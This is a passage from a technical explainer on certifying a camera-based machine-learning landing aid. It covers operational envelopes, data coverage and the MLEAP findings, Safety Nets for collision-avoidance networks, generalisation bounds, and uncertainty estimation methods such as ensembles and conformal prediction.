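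### Conditions missing from the table

The six ranges describe only where the aircraft is and which way it points. "Clear daylight" describes the lighting too loosely, since it includes both a high sun behind the aircraft and a low sun directly behind the runway. Engineers could instead set a minimum angle between the sun and the camera's line of sight. A computer can calculate the actual angle from the time and the aircraft's position and attitude.

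The condition on runway markings requires stripes but does not limit wear, rubber deposits or snow. It also does not require the runway database to be current. Bougacha and colleagues found that a public database of runway corners was usually wrong by a few metres, and sometimes by more after repainting. The landing aid's solver relies on such coordinates. If an airport moves its threshold 100 metres and nobody updates the database, the solver could misplace the aircraft by a similar distance even when the network finds every corner exactly.

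Kaakai and colleagues divide the quantities in an envelope into environmental conditions, operational conditions such as speed and angle, and the health of the system. Neither the table nor the written conditions cover system health, so an aircraft with a dirty lens or a slightly bent camera mount is still inside the envelope. They also omit runway works, which can involve vehicles, painted crosses and temporary thresholds, even in clear daylight. Airports announce planned works in notices to pilots, so designers could exclude any runway with such a notice in force.

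No list of conditions will ever be complete, so designers must also specify how to treat unlisted ones. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes for this in OpenODD, a format from the automation standards body ASAM. Restrictive mode treats anything unlisted as outside the envelope, while permissive mode treats it as inside. Werner and colleagues come closer to the permissive mode. They assume that unlisted attributes have no effect on the system, but add that developers must validate this assumption.

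The restrictive mode is safer, but nobody could apply it to every detail in a photograph, such as the colour of the grass. OpenODD lets designers choose a mode for each attribute. For the landing aid, they could sensibly use the restrictive mode for weather, markings and runway status, and the permissive mode for surrounding scenery, with tests to confirm that the scenery makes no difference.

### From aircraft limits to image limits

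Even a good list of this kind describes the world outside the aircraft, while the network receives pixels. One can write an image as

image = g(s, e)

where s stands for the six numbers in the table, e for everything else that affects the picture, and g for the camera. Limiting s does not limit the image unless someone also limits e, which includes the runway's width, the light, the season and the state of the lens.

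A limit on distance from the runway does not translate into a limit on the runway's size in the image, because runways differ in width. In an image with a 60-degree field of view and 1,024 pixels across, the format in LARD 2.0, a 45-metre-wide runway three miles away is about seven pixels wide, exactly the same as a 30-metre-wide runway two miles away. Nor does a limit on an image property such as brightness translate into a limit on the scene, since very different scenes can be equally bright.

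Dario and colleagues compared LARD's original training images with the 2024 ranges. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images, about 64 per cent, fell within those ranges, although the collection was made for the same landing task. They removed the rest before training. They could check only the geometry, because the images come with no record of weather or lighting.

The geometric boundary is slightly imprecise. Bougacha and colleagues produced each scene with several virtual globes and flight simulators, which place the same runway in slightly different positions, so an aircraft just inside the limits in one source can be just outside them in another. Combined rotations add to the imprecision, because rolling and then pitching an aircraft also changes its yaw relative to the runway. The team therefore created an "Extended ODD" band for cases that exceed a normal range but stay within twice the limit.

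Cappi and colleagues narrow the gap by two means. Where a limit is geometric, they calculate where the runway can appear in the picture. For the rest, they ask experts which visible features matter:

- Primary features, such as the four-sided shape and main markings, must be present for something to be a runway.
- Secondary features, such as taxiways or tyre marks, support the identification, but the network must also work without them.
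- Tertiary features, such as the colour of nearby vegetation, should make no difference.
- A last group, such as cars or a central barrier, shows that the object is really something else, such as a motorway.

These lists give testers specific things to try, such as erasing the tyre marks from an image and running the network again. The lists have to vary with distance, because markings that are plain at 300 metres are invisible at three miles. They consist of features that people notice, but as Werner and colleagues point out, developers do not know which patterns in the data matter most to a network, and some of those patterns may have no name.

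### Deriving the envelope from data

Experts can often state the range of one quantity but not how the quantities depend on each other. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose calculating the envelope from recorded states instead. Each recorded state xᵢ, a list of numbers such as distance and descent angle, becomes an anchor. A new state x receives a score for its closeness to each anchor,

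αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)),

which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 further away. The matrix Σᵢ sets how quickly it falls. The scores combine into

α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)),

which is high when x is very near one anchor or fairly near several. The state is inside the envelope if α(x) reaches a threshold ζ.

Suppose the only anchors are descent angles of 3.0 and 3.2 degrees, and each score has a width of 0.2 degrees. An angle of 3.1 degrees then scores 0.99, and one of 3.8 degrees scores 0.01.

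The program sets the widths from the gaps between neighbouring anchors, and makes them narrower around isolated points so that one odd recording does not bring a large region into the envelope. It chooses ζ using held-out recordings and a limit on excluding valid states. If engineers supply examples that must stay outside the envelope, the program lowers the nearby scores until those examples fall below a set value.

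Christensen and colleagues tested the method on vertical and horizontal collision avoidance, using 622,110 and 385,925 anchors respectively. Experts had already defined an envelope for each, so the team could compare the results with these envelopes on a million test states. With a budget of 10 per cent, more than 99 per cent of the states that the method placed inside the envelope were also inside the experts' envelope. But the method identified only 59 per cent of the valid states for the vertical component and 46 per cent for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the known envelopes.

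They also compared it with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. With one region removed from the vertical data, the hull still admitted 55 per cent of test points in that region, while the new method admitted 4 per cent. Supplying points from the region as counterexamples reduced the new method's figure to 0.6 per cent.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that an envelope made this way shows where data are plentiful, not where operation is safe. If pilots often land towards a low sun and the network often fails there, those approaches will still be well inside the envelope. Conditions that nobody recorded are supposed to fall outside it, but they do so only if they change one of the recorded numbers. An approach to a snow-covered runway can have exactly the same distance and angles as one to a dry runway, so a landing aid with an envelope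 derived from those six numbers would accept both. Christensen and colleagues also did not test how the method performs when service conditions differ from those during development.

They offer the method as a supplement to expert judgement, which seems right. It would be particularly useful for checking an expert's table. If the table includes a region that the data don't cover, either the team has a gap in its data to fill or no aircraft ever flies in that combination of conditions.

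### Narrow or wide envelopes

Engineers can defend a narrow envelope more easily because they need data for fewer conditions and p_in usually falls, as it did when the developer moved haze outside the envelope. But each added restriction reduces how often pilots can use the aid. If 60 per cent of an airline's landings are in daylight, 70 per cent are in good weather, and 60 per cent are on runways without a close neighbour, and these conditions are independent, pilots can use the aid on only about 25 per cent of landings. Those are mostly landings where they can see the runway well without it.

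A narrow envelope can also force more handovers in the middle of an approach. Under the 2024 ranges, a pilot who banks 12 degrees to correct the aircraft's path 2.8 miles out leaves the envelope. The 2026 ranges allow 30 degrees at that distance and tighten to 10 near the runway. Werner and colleagues' table could not express such a rule because it cannot make one limit depend on another or on time. Bougacha and colleagues express it by dividing the approach into three segments.

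Restrictions that the crew can check before starting an approach are less disruptive than limits that can be exceeded during it. If the runway has no stripes or the sun will have set, the crew can plan to land by other means. With a limit on roll, the crew can lose the aid at any moment.

Widening the envelope adds conditions to test and may raise p_in, but training on a wider range than the approved one seems to reduce accuracy inside the approved range only slightly. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways inside the 2026 limits and another on both those and runways in the extended band. Of 8,178 test runways in the band, the first detector found 57 per cent and the second 95 per cent. On runways inside the limits, the first scored 0.70 on a standard accuracy scale of 0 to 1 and the second 0.63, largely because any runway found in the band was counted as a false alarm.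 Without that penalty, the first scored 0.69 and the second 0.70. The images were synthetic and showed good weather, so the result is not evidence about widening the envelope to rain or darkness.

The experiment also showed that a network does not learn to stop detecting runways at the boundary. The first detector still found more than half of the runways in a band it had not been trained on, so something other than the network has to check the limits in flight.

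For the landing aid, the best compromise is probably to train the model well beyond the limits submitted for approval. The margin covers gusts and small measurement errors, and the developer can ask for wider limits as evidence accumulates. Kaakai et al. and Werner et al. both allow a model's envelope to be larger than that of the system around it.

### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows itself |
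|---|---|
| Leaving out a quantity that matters | Errors cluster at one airport, season or time of day, although every listed value is within limits |
| Turning the limits of an image source into limits on flying | Crews cannot use the aid at dusk or in light rain, and nobody can give an operational reason |
| Using terms that nobody can measure, such as "adverse weather" | Two reviewers sort the same image differently |
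| Measuring distance from different points | Two teams disagree about images near the boundary, always by the same few hundred metres |
| Listing ranges without considering combinations | The envelope includes states that no aircraft flies, and the test data have empty corners |
| Confusing units or scales | Nearly identical inputs have very different "correct" answers |
| Assuming perfect people or instruments | The system works in simulation, but its advice comes too late in trials with pilots |
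| Assuming that the data match the envelope | An audit finds that many training images are outside it |
| Moving the boundary to exclude failures after they occur | p_in improves with each revision while q grows |
| Relying on recorded data alone | The boundary shifts with every new batch of recordings |

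## Showing that data and tests cover the envelope

Engineers who have written an envelope must then show that their data and tests cover all of it. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper calls for test data that cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but it does not specify what level is necessary or how to demonstrate it. To look for methods, the EU funded a two-year research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which announced the final report, describes the findings as support for the agency's rulemaking.

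### Completeness and representativeness

Project slides released by EASA (2024) define a data set as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, and as representative if its key characteristics have a similar distribution to those of the real inputs.

The two aims conflict when a condition is rare. Suppose haze affects one approach in 100. A representative set of 10,000 images contains about 100 hazy ones, which may be too few to train on and are certainly too few to measure a small error rate. A developer who replaces thousands of clear images with hazy ones covers haze better, but the set no longer resembles ordinary flying. *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, calls this trade-off necessary because a network will not learn rare cases properly unless developers increase their share of the data.

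In testing, developers can largely avoid the conflict by measuring each condition separately and weighting each result by how often that condition occurs. If the network makes 10 errors on 5,000 clear images and 250 on 5,000 hazy ones, its error rates are 0.2 and 5 per cent. The plain average is 2.6 per cent, but if one approach in 100 is hazy, the rate in service would be about 0.25 per cent. The weights have to come from flight records, so this only works for conditions that somebody has listed and counted.

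Covering every angle and distance is also not enough if the combinations are unrealistic. Bougacha and colleagues report that the first LARD collection's method of sampling camera positions within a cone produced landings no aircraft would fly. They conclude that such images make it hard to judge how a network would perform in service.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) proposes checking the data for representativeness first, and for completeness only once they pass. If some combinations of conditions are missing, the developer adds data for them and starts again with the representativeness check. This is useful because adding data to fill a gap also changes the proportions of the dataset.

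### What MLEAP found

The MLEAP team found more than 80 methods for assessing data and selected about 20 to test. Few of them measured completeness or representativeness directly, and some gave misleading results.

One was principal component analysis, which reduces a table with many columns to a two-axis plot that preserves as much of the variation as possible. An evenly filled plot is supposed to indicate good coverage. The team applied it to the lookup tables of the drone system ACAS Xu, which hold 600 million points and should be complete, but the plot had clear gaps. According to the full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the likely reason is that most columns contain only 5 to 12 different values. The team treated the result as inconclusive, but a developer who relied on the plot might have searched for data that did not exist.

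A second method searches for combinations of labels that too few examples share. If each runway image has labels for light, surface and markings, the method might report "dusk, any surface, any markings" as too rare. It would then skip "dusk, wet, any markings", since that must be at least as rare. The team tried the method on the passenger list of the *Titanic* and considered it promising. But the results depend on the threshold the user picks for "too few", and somebody must label every image first.

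For the project's visual inspection data, which are photographs of damaged aircraft skin, the slides list only three images of lightning strikes in the test set. A network that detected all three could still miss up to 63 per cent of strikes, at 95 per cent confidence. The team also added altered copies of existing photographs. These filled the plot more densely but showed no new trend in the network's internal activity, so the team concluded that the network had not learned from them. Likewise, brightened and rotated copies of images of 22 runways cannot show how a landing aid will handle a different runway.

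Galibert and colleagues conclude that no tool is sufficient alone and that all need expert interpretation. They think the tools work reasonably well for classification systems, which sort inputs into categories, and much less well for other types. The landing aid's network returns coordinates, so the tools probably work less well for it.

### A million cells

A more direct approach is to divide the envelope into cells and count how many contain data. With ten bins for each of the six geometric quantities in the landing aid's envelope, there are

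10⁶ = 1,000,000 cells.

The 6,410 training images of Dario and colleagues could cover at most 0.64 per cent of the million combinations of bins. Adding light, visibility and runway width, also in ten bins each, would raise the number of combinations to a billion.

Testers of conventional software often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values appears together in at least one test. Six quantities form 15 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 combinations of values, for a total of only 1,500 combinations. Each image covers 15 of them, so covering them all takes at least 100 images, and a good test generator needs only somewhat more.

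Pairwise coverage ensures that if the network fails whenever a steep descent coincides with a strong roll, at least one test will have included that combination. But the tests can easily miss a failure that needs three conditions, because 120 images cover at most 2,400 of the 20,000 combinations of three values, or 12 per cent. Many faults in conventional programs need only one or two conditions, because programmers write branches that test one or two things. A network has no such branches, so there is less reason to expect its failures to be that simple.

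Covering all million cells would still leave the failure rate in each cell unknown. By the 3/n rule for tests with no failures, showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 in every cell would take 3,000 images per cell, or three billion in all.

### Reducing the number of cells

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method that removes cells before anyone tries to fill them. It has five steps:

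1. Group related parameters. Type and intensity of rain could become one measure of precipitation, provided that tests confirm the merger hides no dangerous difference.
2. Find out how the remaining parameters depend on each other. Some relationships follow exactly from physics, while engineers have to estimate others from data.
3. Remove combinations that cannot occur or do not affect safety. For the landing aid, a low sun never stands due north of a runway in Spain. Engineers may remove combinations that are merely improbable only if the certification authority agrees.
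4. Divide each parameter into bins, with smaller bins where small changes matter more.
5. Count the cells that contain at least one test scenario, and write new scenarios for the empty ones until none remain.

Stefani and colleagues demonstrated the method on the open-source version of VCAS, the climb-or-descend adviser. Its five variables are the difference in altitude between two aircraft, the vertical rate of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice.

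| Stage | Cells |
|---|---|
| All five variables, in 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins | 55,296,000 |
| Intruder's vertical rate and previous advice reduced to one bin each | 192,000 |
| Encounters that cannot lead to a conflict, or are moving apart, removed | 76,416 |

The last stage relies partly on a simple calculation. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and the intruder flies level. A conflict means coming within 100 feet vertically. With τ seconds left, only altitude differences up to

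h(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3·τ) feet

can lead to one. Ten seconds before the closest point, the limit is about 630 feet, and the method drops every cell beyond it.

The team then checked 1.97 million rows of data from its earlier simulations. The rows fell into only 2,001 of the 76,416 cells, or 2.6 per cent. They had covered 6,455 cells before the last stage of the method, which discarded more than two-thirds of those cells. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, and Stefani and colleagues regard the list of empty cells as the useful result.

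They say the method cuts the number of cells by about 60 per cent without losing any combination that matters to safety. That figure covers only the last stage. The much larger cut before it came from fixing two variables, and one of those choices is questionable. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, VCAS uses a separate network for each of the nine possible previous advisories. If all nine share a bin, a cell counts as covered even if only one of the networks has run there.

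Excluding cells where the aircraft are moving apart also seems too lenient. If the intruder is 500 feet above and the pilot is descending slowly, the two aircraft are separating, but wrong advice to climb could still bring them together in the next 40 seconds. Such cells belong in the test set because the advice itself can make them dangerous.

Stefani and colleagues state that covering a cell shows only that a test took place there, not that the network behaved correctly. Their method also needs parameters that have a natural order. Brightness can be measured in lux, but the style of a runway's markings has no obvious scale and would need separate treatment.

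### Generalisation bounds

Counting cells gives no error rate. A generalisation bound limits how far a network's true average error can exceed the error measured on examples. For a finished network and n independent test images that played no part in its training, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

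With 10,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to one in 100,000 would take about 15 billion images. The 3/n rule gives the same figure with 300,000 images, but only if the network makes no errors on them.

Calculating a bound from the training images is harder, because the training program chose the weights to suit those very images. If it could have chosen any of M different networks, the margin becomes

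√( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

A network with a million 32-bit weights has an ln M of about 22 million. With 6,410 training images, the margin is about 42, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Researchers have developed better measures of a network's complexity than counting the possibilities. The MLEAP team selected 17 bounds from several branches of theory and found the same pattern. Some bounds were precise for moderately sized networks with plenty of data, but Galibert and colleagues call the results inconclusive for deep networks, the type that interprets images. In its concept paper, EASA still asks developers for quantifiable guarantees, though *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that EASA also accepts there that such bounds are usually too loose for large networks.

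Even a tight bound is guaranteed only if the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive in service. A bound calculated from images inside the envelope therefore limits only p_in. In the illustrative budget, approaches outside the envelope produce most of the dangerous outputs when there is no monitor. Collecting more test images from inside the envelope would tighten the bound but would not reduce the number of dangerous outputs from those approaches.

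MLEAP's work on speech recognition shows how performance can drop when the two distributions differ. An Airbus model that transcribes air traffic control messages performed excellently on Airbus recordings, which came from a few French airports, and poorly on recordings from elsewhere. The team suspected overfitting, meaning that the model had learned peculiarities of its training data, such as the microphones and background noise. A bound based on spare recordings from the same airports could have been valid for those airports without revealing the problem.

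### Estimating how often new conditions will appear

Developers cannot list the conditions they have not thought of, but they can estimate how often such conditions will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / n.

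Suppose analysts sort 10,000 recorded approaches by kind of condition, such as "low sun through haze" or "fresh rubber over the markings". If 12 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next approach will involve an unrecorded kind is 12 / 10,000, or 0.12 per cent, which is about one approach in 830.

If each of the 10,000 approaches is compared with the other 9,999, exactly 12 will be of a kind not found among the others, because 12 kinds appeared only once. If the next approach resembles the earlier ones, its chance of being a new kind is about the same, 12 in 10,000.

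This figure is high for the landing aid. The illustrative budget allowed for only one approach in 1,000 outside the envelope, and new kinds of conditions alone would slightly exceed that if they all fell outside it. Some will be harmless, but the estimate covers only how often new conditions appear, not how the network responds to them.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The approaches are independent and typical of future ones. Ten thousand summer approaches provide no estimate for winter. If 40 aircraft land through the same dust storm, that kind counts 40 times instead of once, and the estimate comes out too low.
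- Analysts have settled how finely to divide conditions. If they treat every approach as unique, N₁ equals n and the estimate is 100 per cent. If they use only "day" and "night", it is zero.
- Somebody notices what is unusual. An analyst who files a runway with painted crosses under "clear daylight" removes a new kind from the count.
- The count is large enough. Twelve could by chance have been 7 or 18, so the estimate is reliable only to within a factor of about two.

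An airline could therefore use its flight records to judge whether it has seen most of what it will encounter on its routes. Recording the approaches takes little effort, but agreeing on how to classify them takes work, and analysts should do it before they look at the results.

### When every grid point can be checked

In a few applications, developers can check a network against the right answer for every input on a fixed list. The best example is collision avoidance, where the networks only compress precomputed tables. The tables for ACAS X, the planned replacement for today's airborne system, hold a score for each possible piece of advice in each situation. They need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB.

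A network that reproduces a table imperfectly may produce advice to turn towards the other aircraft. A Safety Net prevents this at every point in the table by storing corrections. The developer runs the network on every grid point, compares its advice with the table's, and saves the table's advice for each point where they differ. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and gives the stored advice for that point if there is any. Otherwise it uses the network.

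*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports the results for two open-source systems, VCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HCAS:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Turn left or right | Climb or descend |
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
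| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

HCAS needs roughly 7,500 corrections and VCAS roughly 810,000. With them, both systems match the original tables at every grid point, however poor the networks are, because a worse network just needs a longer list of corrections. The developers used the same points for training and testing. This would normally be a serious mistake, but it does no harm here because the network has to memorise a finite table and will never receive an input outside it.

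The space saving is smaller than the 4 GiB figure suggests, because that figure is for ACAS X and both test systems are much smaller. A plain array recording only the best advice, with one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the Safety Net as built. A more compact format could reduce the VCAS version to an estimated 20 MiB. Compression would matter more for the full ACAS Xu, where each network would have to cover about 1.2 billion points, but nobody has yet built a Safety Net of that size.

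The guarantee also depends on how well the table represents real encounters. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots. The table has no grid point for an encounter with a jet at 400 knots, so the system would treat it as a slower encounter.

### Between the grid points

Agreement at every grid point does not guarantee agreement between grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding to the nearest value can shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, a 4.5-degree shift puts the other aircraft almost 800 feet to one side of its true position.

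Rounding can also change the advice. The original tables contain a score for each option, and the original system interpolates between neighbouring points. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grid point | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Second grid point | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Halfway between, interpolated | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Halfway between the two grid points, the original system would advise the pilot to fly straight on. A Safety Net would advise a left or right turn there, depending on how it rounded, even though it matches the original at both grid points.

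Formal verification can close this gap by proving a statement about every point in a region. An earlier Safety Net, which Damour and colleagues published in 2021, divided the space into boxes. For each box, a program calculated which advice the network could give anywhere inside, and the developers stored a correction if that advice might differ from the table's. This took 304,000 boxes even for a single value of time and one fixed speed for each aircraft.

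In the most common neural network design, each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. An exact proof about the network may have to consider both possibilities for every neuron, so a network with 300 neurons could require 2³⁰⁰ combinations in the worst case. Faster tools calculate a range of possible values for each layer, but the ranges tend to widen from one layer to the next, so a tool may fail to prove a true statement.

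### Why a camera image allows no such table

The number of possible one-million-pixel colour pictures has more than seven million digits, so no computer could check them all. Storing a sample of pictures and matching each new picture to the nearest stored one would not help either, because two pictures of the same runway in sun and in shade can differ more, pixel by pixel, than pictures of a runway and a taxiway in the same light.

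Images also have no original table to compare with. For collision avoidance, a calculation supplies the right advice for any state, but the right corner coordinates for an image are available only if a person has marked them or a simulator drew the scene. A table based on the six geometric quantities would not replace these labels, because the same position and angles can produce countless different images.

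Proofs can cover regions around known pictures, but the regions are very small. In one MLEAP experiment, the team took 1,312 pictures for a network that recognises craters and tried to prove that slight changes to all the pixels would not alter its answer. When each pixel could change by one level of brightness, the better of two methods succeeded for 1,212 pictures. At two levels, far less than the change a passing cloud makes to the brightness of a runway, it succeeded for 157. The team could not tell whether the network was that fragile or the method was too weak to prove otherwise.

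## Estimating how uncertain the model is

Tests and proofs describe how a network behaves over whole sets of images. In flight, the landing aid also needs to estimate how large its error may be on each image, so that the position solver can give less weight to uncertain corners and a monitor or the crew can reject an uncertain position. Several methods supply such estimates, but most are reliable only on images like those in the development data.

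### Why confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs

A network that sorts images into classes computes a score vᵢ for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ).

A classifier's largest softmax output only compares the available classes with each other, though people often read it as the probability that the network is right. Suppose the classes are "runway" and "taxiway", and the network gives a picture of a motorway scores of 6 and 1. Its confidence in "runway" is then 99.3 per cent, even though neither score measures how much the picture resembles the training data.

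*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that this overconfidence is inherent in networks whose neurons either pass their input on or output zero. If we multiply an input by a growing number t, the neurons eventually stop switching between these two states, after which every class score changes linearly with t. The gap between the top two scores therefore usually keeps growing. With two classes and a gap of 0.4t, the confidence is 60 per cent at t = 1, 88 per cent at t = 5 and 99.97 per cent at t = 20, even though the input is moving further from the training data.

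*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence in an image cannot grow without limit in this way, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues reduced the problem for images by also training the network to give low confidence far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class that dominates the others far from the data. Both remedies target distant inputs, but an image of a closed runway with painted crosses may be very close to the training images.

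A network that returns coordinates has a similar weakness. Valentin and colleagues built one that scores each cell of a grid for each runway corner, applies softmax to the scores, and takes the weighted average position. If a meaningless picture gives every cell the same score, the average is the centre of the picture, which looks like any other coordinate.

### Calibration and sharpness

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence, 70 per cent should be right. For the landing aid, 95 per cent of the 95 per cent margins should contain the true corner, and the same should hold at every other level. Researchers found in 2005 that neural networks were fairly well calibrated, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by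 EASA and the avionics company Daedalean. Later studies found that larger networks and newer training methods had made calibration worse. Developers can often correct the probabilities after training by fitting a simple rescaling to spare data.

An estimate can be calibrated without being useful. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Sharpness is the narrowness of the predictions, which Valentin and colleagues measure by the standard deviation σ that the network outputs. A good landing aid is both calibrated and sharp, with narrow margins on easy images and wide ones on hard images.

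Calibration is also an average, so good results in common conditions can hide bad ones in rare conditions. Suppose haze affects one approach in 100. If the 95 per cent margins contain the true corner on 95.4 per cent of clear approaches but only 55 per cent of hazy ones, the overall figure is still 95 per cent.

### Learned variance

The cheapest way to get a margin for each image is to have the network predict one. For each coordinate it returns a position and a standard deviation σ. If r is the error in the position, the training program minimises

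r² / (2σ²) + ln σ.

The first term penalises a small σ when the error is large, and the second penalises a large σ. For an error of 3 pixels, the total is 4.5 at σ = 1, about 1.6 at σ = 3 and about 2.3 at σ = 10. The minimum is at σ = 3, the size of the error. The error on a future image is unknown, so the program learns the typical error on training images with similar features.

Learned variance therefore mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, such as that caused by blur in a distant corner, along with any errors the network regularly makes on familiar images. The network can't learn how large its errors are on unfamiliar images because it has no examples of them. Cima and colleagues consider the method meaningful only for data from the expected distribution.

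### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of networks that developers train separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. The training data force the networks to agree on familiar images but leave them freer to differ elsewhere, so their disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. If each of M networks returns a position μₘ and a standard deviation σₘ, and μ̄ is the average position, then

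total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

The first term is the average learned variance, and the second measures disagreement among the networks. Suppose five networks place a corner at horizontal pixels 412, 413, 411, 412 and 412. The standard deviation of their predictions is 0.6 pixels. If they place a snow-covered corner at 396, 420, 431, 405 and 448, the standard deviation is 18 pixels.

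Networks that learned from the same images can also make the same mistake. On a runway closed with painted crosses, all five may find the corners perfectly and agree that the aircraft is well placed to land. Using networks of different designs may help. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) compared two runway detectors and found no clear correlation between their accuracy on the same images. But both detectors performed very well on those images, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would behave in conditions neither was trained for.

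Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the neurons at each step. The Monte Carlo version continues this random switching in flight. The system processes each image perhaps 20 times and measures the spread of the answers. The spread depends partly on the share of neurons switched off, which the developer chooses. The same image can also give different results each time it is evaluated, unless the developer fixes in advance which neurons are switched off in each of the 20 passes.

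Comparing the model's outputs on successive video frames takes less computation than either method and can expose an isolated glitch. But Cima and colleagues expect errors caused by a lack of training data to persist from frame to frame, so the outputs would be consistent but wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets margins from a network's errors on spare data, whatever the network's design. For the landing aid, it could work as follows:

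1. Collect n = 999 calibration approaches that played no part in training and for which the true corner positions are known.
2. Give each approach a score, such as the largest corner error in pixels at any point during it.
3. Choose an error level α, the share of approaches on which the margin may fail. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With α = 1 per cent, k = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990.
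4. In flight, draw a circle around each predicted corner with that score as its radius.

If the 990th smallest score is 4 pixels, every circle has a radius of 4 pixels. The chance that all the circles on the next approach contain their true corners is then at least 99 per cent.

Assume the new approach and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. When all 1,000 scores are ranked from smallest to largest, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank. It is no larger than the 990th smallest old score exactly when its rank is 990 or lower, which has a probability of 990/1,000. Ties can only raise this probability.

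The argument holds for any network, though a bad one gets wide circles, but it requires exchangeability. Independent approaches from a single distribution are exchangeable. A foggy approach is not exchangeable with 999 clear ones, because its score is more likely to rank near the top. Individual video frames would also break the assumption, so the example scores whole approaches.

The 99 per cent is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has only one. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the distribution of the true coverage for a particular set. With 999 cases and a 1 per cent level, the true miss rate would usually be between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. The 99 per cent is an average over conditions too, and in general no method can guarantee the same coverage for every individual input without further assumptions. Developers can calibrate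 separately for haze, but only if they have enough hazy approaches.

Choosing which outputs to trust can also weaken the guarantee. Developers can divide each error by the learned σ before ranking, so that the circles vary in size, and have the aid reject any image with large circles. Suppose the circles miss on 10 of 1,000 approaches, and the aid accepts only the 500 approaches with the smallest circles. If all 10 misses are among those 500, the miss rate rises from 1 per cent across all approaches to 2 per cent on the accepted ones.

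The methods differ greatly in how long they take to run. The first figure in the table comes from Klushyn and colleagues, who timed a small keypoint network on a data-centre graphics processor. The network took 20.7 milliseconds per image without any uncertainty estimate. The other figures are multiples of that time, assuming the passes run one after another. A camera running at 30 frames a second allows 33 milliseconds per image.

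| Method | Uncertainty measured | Time per image | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned variance | Mainly aleatoric | 23.9 ms | Extra outputs to train and calibrate |
| Ensemble of five | Epistemic, and aleatoric if each network also predicts a variance | About 103 ms | Five times the training and memory |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 passes | Epistemic, approximately | About 413 ms | Network must include dropout |
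| Conformal prediction | Total error on the calibration data, without separating the two types | About 20.7 ms | Labelled calibration data |

### Very small error levels

An error level of 1 in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 calibration cases. With fewer, k is larger than n, so there is no k-th score, and only an infinitely wide margin keeps the guarantee. With exactly 99,999 cases, the margin is the largest error in the set.

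Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds p is (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula behind the 3/n rule. For p = 1 in 100,000 and n = 99,999, that chance is about 37 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 approaches, as many as direct testing requires.

Pasche and colleagues try to manage with less data by extrapolating. They fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the largest scores. If a share s of the scores lies above a threshold u, the margin is

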